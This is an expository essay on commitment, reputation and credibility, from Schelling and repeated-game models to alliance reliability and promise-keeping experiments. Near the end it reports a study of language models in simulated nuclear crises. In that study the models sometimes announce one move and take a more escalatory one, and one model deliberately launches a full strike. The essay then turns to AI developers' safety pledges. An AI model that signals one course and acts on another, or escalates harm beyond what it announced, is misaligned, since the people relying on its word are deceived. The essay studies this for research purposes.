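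A sunk cost gives the new management no reason to keep its predecessors' word, but a penalty for breach still gives it a reason if it cares about the penalty and would not gain too much from cheating. If the penalty is 40 and the probability q of incurring it is 0.2, the expected loss of 8 deters a breach worth 5 but not one worth 10. Installment costs can provide new evidence with each payment, but only if the party could have stopped paying. If the old management made the payments impossible to cancel, the new management will continue them whatever its intentions.

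## Repeated dealings and reputation

Often the only penalty for breaking one's word is that others will not believe it next time. This matters to a party with many opponents, such as an insurance company that has future claims to consider. Schelling points out that a party can also pledge its reputation to a single opponent if the two will meet again. A negotiator can tell the other side that he has to stand firm because, if he gave way now, they would expect him to give way in all their later negotiations. A state makes the same argument when it threatens to resist a small local attack, since keeping its later threats credible may be worth a fight even if the territory is not.

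Such a pledge helps a party more when it has more dealings ahead of it. A union that bargains with many plants can say that a concession at one would weaken its position at the others. An employer with one plant and one union can't make this argument, so the union has the advantage.

An opponent cannot release someone from a threat backed by reputation, though both might like to drop it. Even if he says he will think no less of the threatener for backing down, he can't choose to forget what he has seen.

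### Splitting a large commitment into small ones

Schelling suggests dividing a threat into a series of smaller ones, so that the threatener can show, by punishing the first few breaches, that he will punish later ones. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid if the recipient misuses any of it is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt both sides. A threat to cut the aid slightly after each small misuse is easier to believe, and a few cuts may remove any doubt. If the only punishment threatened is a large one, the opponent can likewise advance in steps that are each too small to provoke it.

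Schelling imagines two people who are each willing to promise the Red Cross a million dollars if the other gives the same amount. Whoever gives second is tempted to keep his money, and fear of this may stop them from agreeing. If they give in small instalments instead, neither ever risks more than one instalment.

Suppose each person gives in ten instalments of $100,000 and values the other's gift at twice the cost of his own. Someone who cheats on the first instalment saves $100,000 but loses nine more exchanges, each of which would have left him $100,000 better off, so he has a good reason to pay.

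When a deal is split into ten instalments, a selfish party has no future exchanges to lose by cheating on the tenth. If both parties expect cheating then, the tenth exchange no longer deters cheating on the ninth. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to every earlier instalment, and the arrangement collapses. Selfish people who reason this way can trust each other only if they don't know which exchange will be the last.

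### When keeping one's word pays

Suppose other people's trust is worth v to a party each period, a single breach would gain it g, and a breach becomes known with probability q. Once a breach is known, nobody trusts the party again. Let d be the discount factor, which is the value today of 1 received next period. It is lower for an impatient party and for one whose dealings may soon end. If the relationship has a 20 per cent chance of ending each period for some unrelated reason, d cannot be more than 0.8.

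A party that always keeps its word gets v now, dv from the next period, d²v from the one after, and so on, which adds up to v/(1 − d). A party that breaks its word once gains g immediately. With probability q, it then loses everything from the next period onwards, which is worth dv/(1 − d) today. Keeping its word therefore pays when

g ≤ dqv / (1 − d).

With v = 10 and g = 30, the party must value the future at least this much:

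| Chance that a breach becomes known (q) | Lowest d at which keeping pays | Average number of periods, if d is the chance of continuing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | about 0.86 | 7 |
| 0.2 | about 0.94 | 16 |
| 0.05 | about 0.98 | 61 |
| 0 | none | none |

Patience can make up for poor detection, but not when q is 0, because a breach then goes undetected and has no effect on the party's future.

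The inequality also sets a limit on the temptation a reputation can withstand. With d at 0.95 and q at 0.2, the limit is 38. A party may resist temptations of 30 for decades and give in the first time it could gain 100. Competition can raise g, as it may for AI developers racing to release a system.

Splitting a bargain helps because it shortens the wait for the penalty. Suppose the figures above describe a bargain made once a year, with certain detection. If the parties replace it with ten bargains a year, each a tenth of the size, the party still needs a d of 0.75, but only from one bargain to the next. Over a year, that is equivalent to a d of about 0.06 (0.75^10), so even a party that gives the relationship only a 50% chance of surviving the year will keep its word. This works only if the other side notices each small breach before the next bargain, and small breaches may be harder to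 notice.

The same calculation applies to threats if g is what the threatener would gain by backing down. For threats, q is usually close to 1 because the opponent knows whether he was punished. Reputation should therefore support threats more easily than promises whose performance is hidden.

### False alarms

The inequality assumes that observers never accuse a party that kept its word. If they do so with probability f in each period, the condition becomes

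g ≤ d(q − f)v / (1 − d(1 − f)).

False alarms weaken the incentive in two ways. A party that keeps its word still risks losing trust, so breaking its word raises that risk only from f to q. The trust is also worth less, because the party will probably lose it to a false alarm eventually. With d at 0.95 and q at 0.2, a false alarm rate of 2 per cent lowers the limit from 38 to about 25, so a party with a temptation of 30 would no longer keep its word.

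*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel. Each firm has agreed to restrict its output but cannot see what the others produce. It sees only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats or if demand is weak. In equilibrium, a low enough price sets off a price war even though nobody has cheated. The firms may know that weak demand is the cause, but if they ignored low prices, cheating would be profitable.

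But the punishment need not be permanent. Suppose d is 0.95, v is 10 and g is 30, as before, and observers catch half of all breaches and wrongly suspect a faithful party in 5 per cent of periods. If one alarm ends trust permanently, the relationship is worth about 103 to a faithful party at the start. If an alarm suspends trust for 15 periods, it is worth about 132, and the party still does better by staying faithful than by cheating. With a suspension of 14 periods, it would do better by cheating. Observers who want to be forgiving therefore need to know roughly how much the party would gain from a breach.

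All the firms in the cartel see the same price, so they can agree on when a price war has started and when it should stop. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that most work on repeated cooperation assumes public evidence of this kind. When each side has only private impressions, one side may see the other's punishment as unprovoked aggression, as the two states did in their example.

### Reputation as a belief about type

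So far we have assumed that everyone knows the party's preferences, and that its reputation is only a shared expectation that others will stop trusting it after a breach. This kind of reputation cannot sustain trust when everyone knows which round is the last. Selten showed this with the example of a chain store, and found the conclusion so hard to accept that he called it a paradox.

A monopolist has shops in 20 towns, and one possible rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. A rival gets 0 by staying out, 1/2 by entering if the monopolist accepts it, and −1/2 if the monopolist starts a price war. In each town, the monopolist gets more than 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if it accepts the rival and −1 if it fights. Its only reason to fight is to deter later rivals. None remain after the twentieth town, so it will not fight there. Fighting in the nineteenth town then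 cannot deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. One would nevertheless expect it to fight early entrants to deter later ones.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small doubt about the monopolist's type. Suppose the rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that it enjoys price wars and will always fight. An ordinary monopolist now has a reputation to protect, because a single concession would prove that it is ordinary. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first 17 rivals stay out. If the chance is only one in a thousand, the first 11 still stay out.

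With the 10 per cent doubt, the eighteenth rival enters. An ordinary monopolist fights it with probability 1/3. If the rival does meet a price war, the probability that the monopolist enjoys fighting rises by Bayes' rule to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25,

and this is just enough to make the next rival hesitate. In the last town, an ordinary monopolist never fights.

The ordinary monopolist's reliability, r, is therefore 1 in the first 16 towns, 1/3 in the eighteenth and 0 in the last, although its preferences never change. Rivals who stay out early on are right to believe the threat, even though they think the monopolist is probably ordinary.

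Reputation can be expensive when both sides have one to protect. In a second model, a single rival can enter repeatedly, and the monopolist is also unsure about the rival's preferences. Each may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored the same effects with more institutional detail in a companion article. The four economists together showed that doubt about players' types can also support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

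These results depend on particular equilibria. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a guarantee that holds in every Nash equilibrium. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and know everything that happened before. If they give any positive probability to his being a type that always takes the action he would most like to commit to, and he is patient enough, he gets nearly as much as if he could commit to it.

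Suppose a baker decides each morning whether to use good flour, while that day's customer decides whether to order. Everyone learns afterwards which flour he used. Customers order only if they think good flour is at least 80 per cent likely, and they start with a 1 per cent belief that he is the type who always uses it. If a customer stays away because good flour seems less likely than that, and the baker uses it anyway, then by Bayes' rule the belief that he always uses it grows by a factor of more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. Twenty such increases would raise the belief from 1 per cent to above 80 per cent, so at most 20 customers can stay away if he keeps using good flour.

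If each order is worth 10 to the baker and other days are worth nothing, he can be sure of an average of at least 10 × d²⁰ a day. That is about 8.2 when d is 0.99 and 9.8 when d is 0.999.

The customers in this example learn about the flour even when they do not order, but a supplier who refuses a customer credit never finds out whether that customer would have paid. Fudenberg and Levine say their result must be modified when observers cannot tell different plans apart in this way, so it is of little help to an honest customer whom nobody will trust.

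### Reputations that fade

Now suppose customers never learn which flour the baker used and have only the taste of the bread to go on. The bread turns out well 90 per cent of the time with good flour and 60 per cent with bad. After many good loaves, they are 99 per cent sure that he is the committed type, and they assume that any other baker would always use bad flour. One bad loaf then lowers their belief only to

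0.99 × 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.4) ≈ 0.96.

An ordinary baker can therefore save money on flour today with almost no harm to his reputation. The same is true tomorrow, but the harm adds up. If he uses bad flour for 20 days and gets a typical run of 8 bad loaves and 12 good ones, the belief falls to about 0.16.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this happens in general. When observers see conduct only through noisy signals, a party cannot permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that would not be in its interest in a single round. If an ordinary party always imitated the committed type, observers would learn nothing about its type from the signals, so it would gain nothing by continuing. It therefore cheats at least some of the time, and observers almost certainly discover its type eventually. Their later paper,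 *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), extends the result to cases where the party does not know what observers think of it.

Perfect observation avoids the problem, because then a single breach reveals the party's type and it always has something to lose.

The result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, which they later extended to noisy signals, because the guarantee concerns a party's average payoff as calculated at the beginning. A patient party may enjoy its reputation for a long time before losing it. In an example from Cripps and colleagues, honoring a commitment to a trusting partner is worth 2 a period. With signals as noisy as the bread, a patient party that everyone knows to be ordinary can average at most about 1.67. A small doubt about whether it is ordinary raises this to nearly 2 at the outset, but the advantage eventually disappears.

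A reputation need not disappear if the party's type can change. A new owner may take over the bakery at any time, so customers never become certain what kind of owner it has, and each loaf continues to affect their opinion. Turnover makes old evidence less useful, as it did for costly signals, but it also gives the current owner a lasting reason to behave well.

### What small promises can teach

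By Bayes' rule, a party's long record of keeping its word is evidence that it can be trusted with something larger only if an unreliable party would have been less likely to produce the same record.

Suppose a steadfast party keeps every promise, while a prudent one keeps a promise only when it gains by doing so. With d at 0.95, q at 0.2 and v at 10, a prudent party keeps any promise that it would gain less than 38 by breaking. An observer who thinks the two types equally likely sees a party keep a promise that it could have gained 5 by breaking. Both types would have kept it, so the probability that the party is steadfast stays at 0.5, even after a hundred such promises. If the party then makes a promise that it could gain 100 by breaking, which only a steadfast party would keep, its perceived reliability, p, should also be 0.5, although an observer who only counted kept promises would put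 it near 1.

A record of small promises can still rule out some types. A third, reckless type might break half its small promises and every large one. If the three types are equally likely at first and observers see every breach, ten kept small promises practically eliminate the reckless type and raise the probability that the party is steadfast from 1/3 to almost 1/2, which is the limit however many small promises it keeps. If only one breach in five becomes known, a reckless party has a 35 per cent chance of a clean record after ten small promises, so a clean record raises the probability only to about 0.43.

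Schelling recommends small preparatory bargains before a large one, but he claims only that they let each side show that it understands the value of future trust. Keeping them is good evidence that a party is not reckless, which is enough if a prudent party would also have reason to keep the large bargain.

An observer can distinguish a steadfast party from a prudent one only after seeing it resist a temptation larger than any penalty it could expect. Such evidence is hard to get when performance is hidden. A low q reduces the expected penalty, so even modest temptations would separate the two types, but it also means observers usually cannot tell whether a party gave in.

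### Trust built up to be exploited

A dishonest party may keep small promises because doing so leads to larger ones. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. That person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. This can support long relationships without binding contracts, but it also gives an enemy a reason to act like a friend until there is more to gain by exploiting the reputation.

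Suppose a bookkeeper earns a fee of 10 a month and has a monthly discount factor of 0.95. His client lets him handle 1 in the first month, doubles the sum each month until it reaches 256, and then keeps it there. The client would notice any theft and dismiss him. His future fees are worth 190, so he steals the 256 in the ninth month. He could have stolen 128 in the eighth month, but waiting was better for him.

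For eight months, a thief and an honest bookkeeper behave identically. The better the thief's prospects of handling a large sum, the more careful he is with small ones. Even perfect detection doesn't help the client, because it comes too late. The client would have been safer never entrusting him with more than 128, since the thief would then have earned more by staying honest. This limit depends on the fees the bookkeeper expects to earn, so it would have to be lower if he were about to retire.

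### Resolve and restraint

The chain store needs a reputation only for fighting, because it cannot attack a rival that stays out. States can attack opponents who have complied with their demands, so Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that they need a reputation for restraint as well as resolve. A punishment's deterrent value is proportional to how much a provocation raises the adversary's probability of suffering it. If the adversary puts that probability at 0.9 after a provocation and 0.1 without one, the difference is 0.8. If the state frightens the adversary into raising its estimate for the case without provocation to 0.6, the difference falls to 0.3, even though the state is no less likely to retaliate.

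This makes general unpredictability a poor strategy. A state may want to hide when and where it will strike, but it should want its adversaries to be as sure as possible about what would provoke a strike. Myerson also notes that leaders who say appeasement only encourages further demands should not want adversaries to believe this about appeasing them, since an adversary who gives in to their threats is doing exactly that.

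Weak states tend to have more trouble proving their resolve, because fighting is dangerous for them, while powerful states tend to have more trouble proving their restraint. Voters in powerful states may make restraint harder to prove, because they are inclined to trust their own leaders and so overlook how much an adversary distrusts those leaders. They then reward displays of toughness and may treat assurances to an adversary as weakness.

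A state's reputation consists of what others think of it, and for deterrence, adversaries' opinions matter most. But an adversary has no reason to say honestly whether it thinks a state keeps its word. Myerson therefore suggests relying on the public judgement of independent countries, which are free to criticise the state but not too hostile to admit when it has acted properly. Their judgement is useful only if it roughly matches what adversaries privately think. Whether states do acquire reputations of this kind is a separate empirical question.

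Myerson disagrees with Schelling about how precisely to state a threat. Schelling wants to leave as little discretion as possible, so that the threatener cannot talk himself out of punishing. Myerson replies that no finite set of words can cover every case, and that an adversary may find some harmful act that the words allow. He would state general principles and let sympathetic observers interpret them. This closes the adversary's loopholes, but it also lets the threatener talk himself out of punishing again, unless the observers are prepared to say when he has failed to act.

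### Private reassurance and public records

Observers can judge only what they hear about, so a party may have to decide whether to reassure an adversary in public or in private. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025), a working paper, extends Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work on mistrust between parties that may be normal or bad (always aggressive). The parties are two groups, and in each period an old person from one meets a young person from the other. Each person remembers only one earlier meeting and may remember it wrongly, but an old person can give something up to send the young one a private message of reassurance.

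Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that these private messages make conflict between normal groups less likely to start but do not shorten it once it has begun. It then ends only when a young person mistakes an aggressive act for a peaceful one. If this happens one time in ten, conflicts last ten periods on average.

Their proof has gaps. They argue that old people with peaceful memories would not pay for a message because they gain less from it than people with alarming memories. But the message can work only on a normal listener, and people with peaceful memories think a normal listener is more likely, so they should gain more. In their equilibrium for cheap messages, senders also offer reassurance and then attack, while some listeners hold back, but a listener who foresaw the attack would not hold back. The conclusions about how conflicts start and how long they last are uncertain until someone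 repairs these steps.

The paper's argument about leaks seems stronger. Suppose a message sometimes becomes public, along with what happened next. If both sides kept the peace, everyone learns that both groups are normal, since a bad group would have fought. Later generations can then expect peace and have no reason to break it. If the reassurance failed, later generations may all expect conflict, and each side's best response is then to fight, even if both groups are normal. A lucky misreading can no longer end the conflict, because nobody relies on private memories. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call these outcomes a peace trap and a conflict trap, and find that both are possible however rare leaks are.

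They recommend public pledges where people would treat one visible success as a reason to keep trusting each other, and private channels where they would not. But the same conditions allow either trap, so a government cannot use the model to predict how its audience will react.

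## How accurately observers judge reliability

To measure how accurately observers judge reliability, a researcher must know how often parties kept their commitments (r) and what others had expected of them (p). Historical records rarely show both. Governments seldom write down the probability that an enemy will fight, and nobody learns what a state would have done in a crisis that never happened. Researchers who study states therefore tend to measure one quantity and guess at the other. Experimenters can record both, but usually with much smaller stakes.

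### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), divided the evidence that observers use into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a promise. Honest and dishonest parties can send the same signal. An index is a statement or act that observers believe to be inseparable from a party's real capabilities or intentions. A government's announcement that it will defend an ally is a signal, while the size of its army and a private remark that a spy overhears are indices.

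An index convinces observers only because they think nobody can fake it, and they may be wrong. A government that knows an enemy is tapping its telephones can stage a conversation, and the enemy will probably trust what it overhears more than any official statement. A long record of kept promises can also serve as an index, but the theory of repeated dealings shows that an unreliable party may keep small promises to profit from breaking a large one.

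Some scholars of international politics think that governments judge an opponent's reliability mainly by what it can do now and how much it cares about the issue. Others think that governments also look at what it did last time.

### Whether backing down invites challenges

Schelling argued during the Cold War that if the United States failed to resist Soviet probes in one place, it would face bolder ones elsewhere. Daryl Press disputed this in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), arguing that leaders judge a threat by the threatener's current power and interests. In case studies of the 1930s and the Cold War, he found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted their opponents' behaviour from how often those opponents had backed down before.

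Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion from psychology in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that an adversary can earn a reputation for resolve but not for weakness, because observers attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they want to circumstances. When an adversary stands firm, the observer concludes that it is resolute. When it backs down, the observer credits the situation and does not expect the adversary to back down again.

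Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, tested these claims on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to open fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they asked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having backed down if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force, and they gradually reduced the weight of that episode over ten years.

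| Countries compared | Chance of facing a new challenge |
| --- | --- |
| Yielded last year, against not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the challenger it yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, against not in ten years (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 per cent higher |

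The first figure adjusts for the number of disputes a country had recently been in. Without that adjustment, the figure was more than two and a half times, so some of the apparent effect came from countries that are often in disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found the effect when they used a different data set on crises, and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. The effect was smaller than that of many measures of power, and it persisted after the leader who had backed down left office.

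Two of the figures need more caution. The benefit of a military victory disappears unless the analysis adjusts for past disputes. The fifteenfold difference is between countries that have just had a territorial quarrel and many that may have none, so it probably reflects the quarrel as well as the reputation.

This evidence counts against the claim that past conduct makes no difference, but it conflicts with Press's case studies less than it seems to. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that a country's past behaviour can shape what others believe about its interests. During a crisis, leaders may say only that their opponent does not care much about the territory, without mentioning the earlier retreat that led them to think so. They are also likely to focus on new information, such as troop movements. A historian who reads only the records of the crisis would then miss the effect of reputation,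 which had already influenced the decision to start it.

Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its leaders noted that Britain had given way over Suez in 1956 and later over Rhodesia, and they inferred that it would not fight for a small colony. They hardly cited this history once the crisis was under way.

Argentina had let Britain's record influence its judgement, but Britain did fight, so the judgement was wrong. The statistical results also do not show whether observers judge accurately. They suggest that potential challengers lower their estimate of a country's resolve (p) after it backs down, but this is right only if the country has become more likely to yield again, or was always more likely to yield than they had thought.

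A retreat can also have the opposite effect on r. When Cambodia seized the container ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, after the American defeat in Vietnam, President Ford responded forcefully to show resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite research showing that, among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute. An observer who expects a country to back down again may therefore underestimate its resolve when it is most anxious to prove itself.

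The sceptics have also narrowed their position. One of them, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in the online magazine War on the Rocks, accepted that a state's past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries, but still rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The statistics partly support this view, because countries outside the original dispute reacted less strongly, and yielding over other issues had no clear effect on territorial challenges.

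### How often allies keep their word

Alliances provide a more direct measure of r, because what each party does in a war can be compared with what it promised in the treaty. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reviews attempts to count how often allies keep these promises. An early study by Alan Sabrosky of wars from 1816 to 1965 found that allies had honoured only 27 per cent of the alliances tested by war. Another early study put the figure at 23 per cent.

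In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) thought these results puzzling, since governments would have little reason to sign treaties that their partners usually ignore. They examined the treaties and found that many applied only to particular enemies or regions, and that many did not require the parties to fight. When they compared what each state did with what it had promised, the share of alliances honoured rose to 74.5 per cent.

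Later researchers extended the data and got lower figures. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, found that allies kept their commitments half the time. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* used updated data and put the figure at about two-thirds.

| Study | Period | Share honoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27 per cent |
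| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5 per cent |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50 per cent |
| *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* | About 200 years | About two-thirds |

Both later studies found that alliances had been less reliable since the Second World War. The drop may partly reflect which wars happened to occur, since *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* traces the low figure for alliances of several countries to a few closely related cases.

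Some of the disagreement concerns what counts as keeping a promise. In 1971 India attacked Pakistan, which was allied with the United States through the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. The United States had limited its obligation under that treaty to communist aggression, so it did not break the treaty by staying out. But Storm notes that a separate 1959 agreement between the United States and Pakistan did apply. A researcher who read only one of the two agreements would misjudge whether the United States had kept its promises.

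The coding can also be too strict. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States did not honour a single alliance commitment after 1945. Storm objects that their method counts a commitment as honoured only if the ally enters the war, which excludes military help short of fighting. Her main example is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. Most American alliances have lasted, which suggests that the partners still think them worth having. If American reliability were really close to zero, those partners would be badly mistaken, so it seems more likely that the measure is wrong.

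Governments seem to notice how others treat their allies. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, also writing in War on the Rocks, mention research showing that countries that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms. But observers do not always want an ally to be loyal to everyone. Henry, in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, argues that if the United States abandoned one ally, others might welcome the decision because they feared being drawn into a larger war. They would be judging whether American interests matched their own rather than whether the United States keeps its word.

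Observers may also rely on a poor index, for example by expecting democracies to be better allies because their leaders answer to voters. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, a research summary from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, reports that reliability depends on a country's strategic situation and its opportunities to go back on its word, rather than on its domestic institutions.

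### Which alliances go to war

All these percentages come from alliances that faced a war. An alliance that deters every attack never enters the data, as Storm emphasises, and wars between states have been fairly rare since 1945. If attackers avoid the alliances they expect to be honoured, the ones they do attack will be less reliable than average.

Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 strong ones the allies would fight with probability 0.9, and in 20 weak ones with probability 0.4, so the average reliability is 0.8. Enemies can roughly tell the two groups apart, and they attack 4 of the strong alliances and 8 of the weak ones. On average, allies will honour 3.6 of the strong alliances attacked and 3.2 of the weak ones, or 6.8 out of 12. A historian who took this 57 per cent as the reliability of all alliances would underestimate it by 23 points.

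The size of this error depends on how well attackers can tell reliable alliances from unreliable ones. If they could not, and attacked 12 alliances at random, allies would honour 80 per cent of them on average, which is the true figure. Taken alone, a low rate in wartime can therefore mean either that alliances are unreliable or that most are reliable and enemies are good at finding the exceptions.

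Selection need not always work this way. A state with a lot to gain may attack even when it fully expects the ally to fight, which would bring some reliable alliances into the data. The measured rates are still probably too low, but nobody can correct them without knowing what the attackers believed.

### Promises nobody can enforce

In a laboratory, a researcher can observe every promise, including those nobody relied on. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg did this in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), using a game in which the receiver of a promise cannot be sure whether it was kept.

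Player A can end the game, which gives each player $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10, and gives A $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. If A ends up with nothing, she does not know whether B kept the $14 or rolled and was unlucky. A gets $10 on average when B rolls, so she earns more on average by trusting B if more than half of the Bs roll.

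When the players could not communicate, about 56 per cent of As trusted their partner and about 44 per cent of Bs rolled. When B could first send a message, which was often a promise to roll, about 74 per cent of As trusted and about 67 per cent of Bs rolled. Trusting therefore returned about $4.40 on average without messages, which was less than As would have earned by not trusting, and about $6.70 with messages, which was more.

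The Bs decided without knowing whether A had trusted them, so this result avoids the selection problem that affects alliances. A's choice shows only whether she thought the risk worth taking, so the result does not measure p exactly. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the theory that selfish players should ignore a free promise about hidden conduct.

Christoph Vanberg investigated the reason in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of players exchanged messages, and he then gave half of them new partners. The players deciding whether to roll knew about the switch, but their partners did not. About 73 per cent rolled for a partner they had made a promise to, but only about 54 per cent rolled for a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else.

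The receivers in the second group had also heard a promise, and could not know that it was now less likely to be kept. Their partners seem to have felt much more bound by their own word than by expectations that someone else had created. This may matter for governments and companies, where the person who makes a promise often leaves before it falls due. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state's reputation for resolve survives a change of leader. If a personal sense of obligation does not, observers may go on trusting a promise after the person who felt bound by it has left. The experiment is weak evidence about states, however, because its subjects were students playing for a few dollars.

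### Announced and actual moves in a simulated crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) separately recorded intentions, actions and opponents' opinions in simulated nuclear crises played by three large language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

In every turn, each model assessed its opponent's credibility and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced a move, which Payne calls its signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The options formed a ladder of 30 steps from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each step a number that the models did not see, up to 1,000 for full nuclear war. He counted an action as matching the signal if their numbers were within 50 points of each other.

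| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated it highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated it not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |

The ratings roughly follow the records. Opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 about equally credible, and both much more credible than Gemini, which had the least consistent record. But the ratings are not probabilities, so the gap between 72 and 51 per cent does not mean that opponents underestimated Claude.

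The task was also easier than most real ones. The program listed an opponent's last five signals beside its actions and marked whether they matched, so no breach went undetected. According to the appendix, a model saw each signal only after the turn was over. The ratings therefore show how well the models summed up a record, not whether they would have believed a signal when they had to act on it.

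Claude matched its signals much more often at low stakes than at high stakes. Below 200 points, 84 per cent of its actions matched. Between 200 and 500 points, only 27 per cent matched and 70 per cent went further than it had announced. Above 500 points, 40 per cent matched and 60 per cent went further. Claude's overall average of 72 per cent implies that about three-quarters of its moves were below 200 points. An opponent that applied this average to a nuclear crisis would have greatly overestimated how closely Claude would stick to its announcements.

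A signal in this game is both a threat to go at least that far and a promise to go no further. At the higher levels Claude almost never did less than it signaled, so its threats were reliable, but its promises to go no further were not. Payne describes its signals as minimum bounds, and says that opponents failed to adjust even though the record they saw showed the pattern.

Some of the contrast comes from how Payne measured it. The steps are close together at the bottom of the ladder and far apart near the top. A model that announced border clashes (60) and launched an all-out conventional war (100) would count as having kept its word, but one that announced a nuclear threat (350) and carried out a limited nuclear strike (450), the next step up, would not. Payne also seems to have grouped the moves by the action taken. An action near the top of the ladder can't fall far short of its signal,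 so this grouping makes high-level moves look more like escalation. An opponent would instead want to know how far Claude tended to go after announcing a given level.

The models' forecasts are a more direct test of judgement. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. On average, GPT-5.2 expected opponents to be 43 points less aggressive than they were, while Gemini expected them to be 55 points more aggressive. These scores depend partly on which opponents each model faced. For example, the other models had to forecast Gemini, which was hard to predict, while Gemini played against itself in only one game.

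The worst errors came when an opponent's incentives changed. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents believed it and pressed their advantage, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, its average action rose from 78 points to 200, and it won six of eight. One turn before the end of one such game, Claude took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test (250 points), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities (850 points). Like Argentina in 1982, Claude had relied too heavily on how its opponent behaved when it had less reason to fight.

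Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, including some in which defeat would destroy the model's country, so the deadline may not have been the only cause of the change. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

One result is easy to misread. In a game against Gemini due to end at turn 20, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat (350) in turn 18 but made only a conventional attack (80). Gemini noted this habit of not following through and forecast an all-out conventional effort for turn 19, but GPT-5.2 launched a full strategic nuclear strike (1,000). Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for restraint, and some of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose the full strike.

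In turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose exactly that. Under the simulation's accident rule, however, any nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rising by one to three steps, and only the player who took the action learns that this has happened. The rule turned GPT-5.2's choice into a full strike, as it did in another game where the model had chosen a final warning (950). Gemini was the only model to choose a full strike deliberately. GPT-5.2's signal in turn 19 was honest, but an opponent that saw only the signal and the result would have recorded a serious deception.

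## AI developers' safety pledges and the record of keeping them

Payne could count how often a model did what it had announced because his program recorded both. Nobody has such a record for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which built the models in his simulation. These companies and other AI developers have made many public safety pledges about testing, securing, disclosing, delaying or withholding their systems. Outsiders can check some of these pledges easily and others hardly at all.

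### The main pledges

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which published them as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of faults (red-teaming), share information about dangers with each other and with governments, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

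Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best. A company slightly behind its rivals could therefore release a new model that the pledge did not cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

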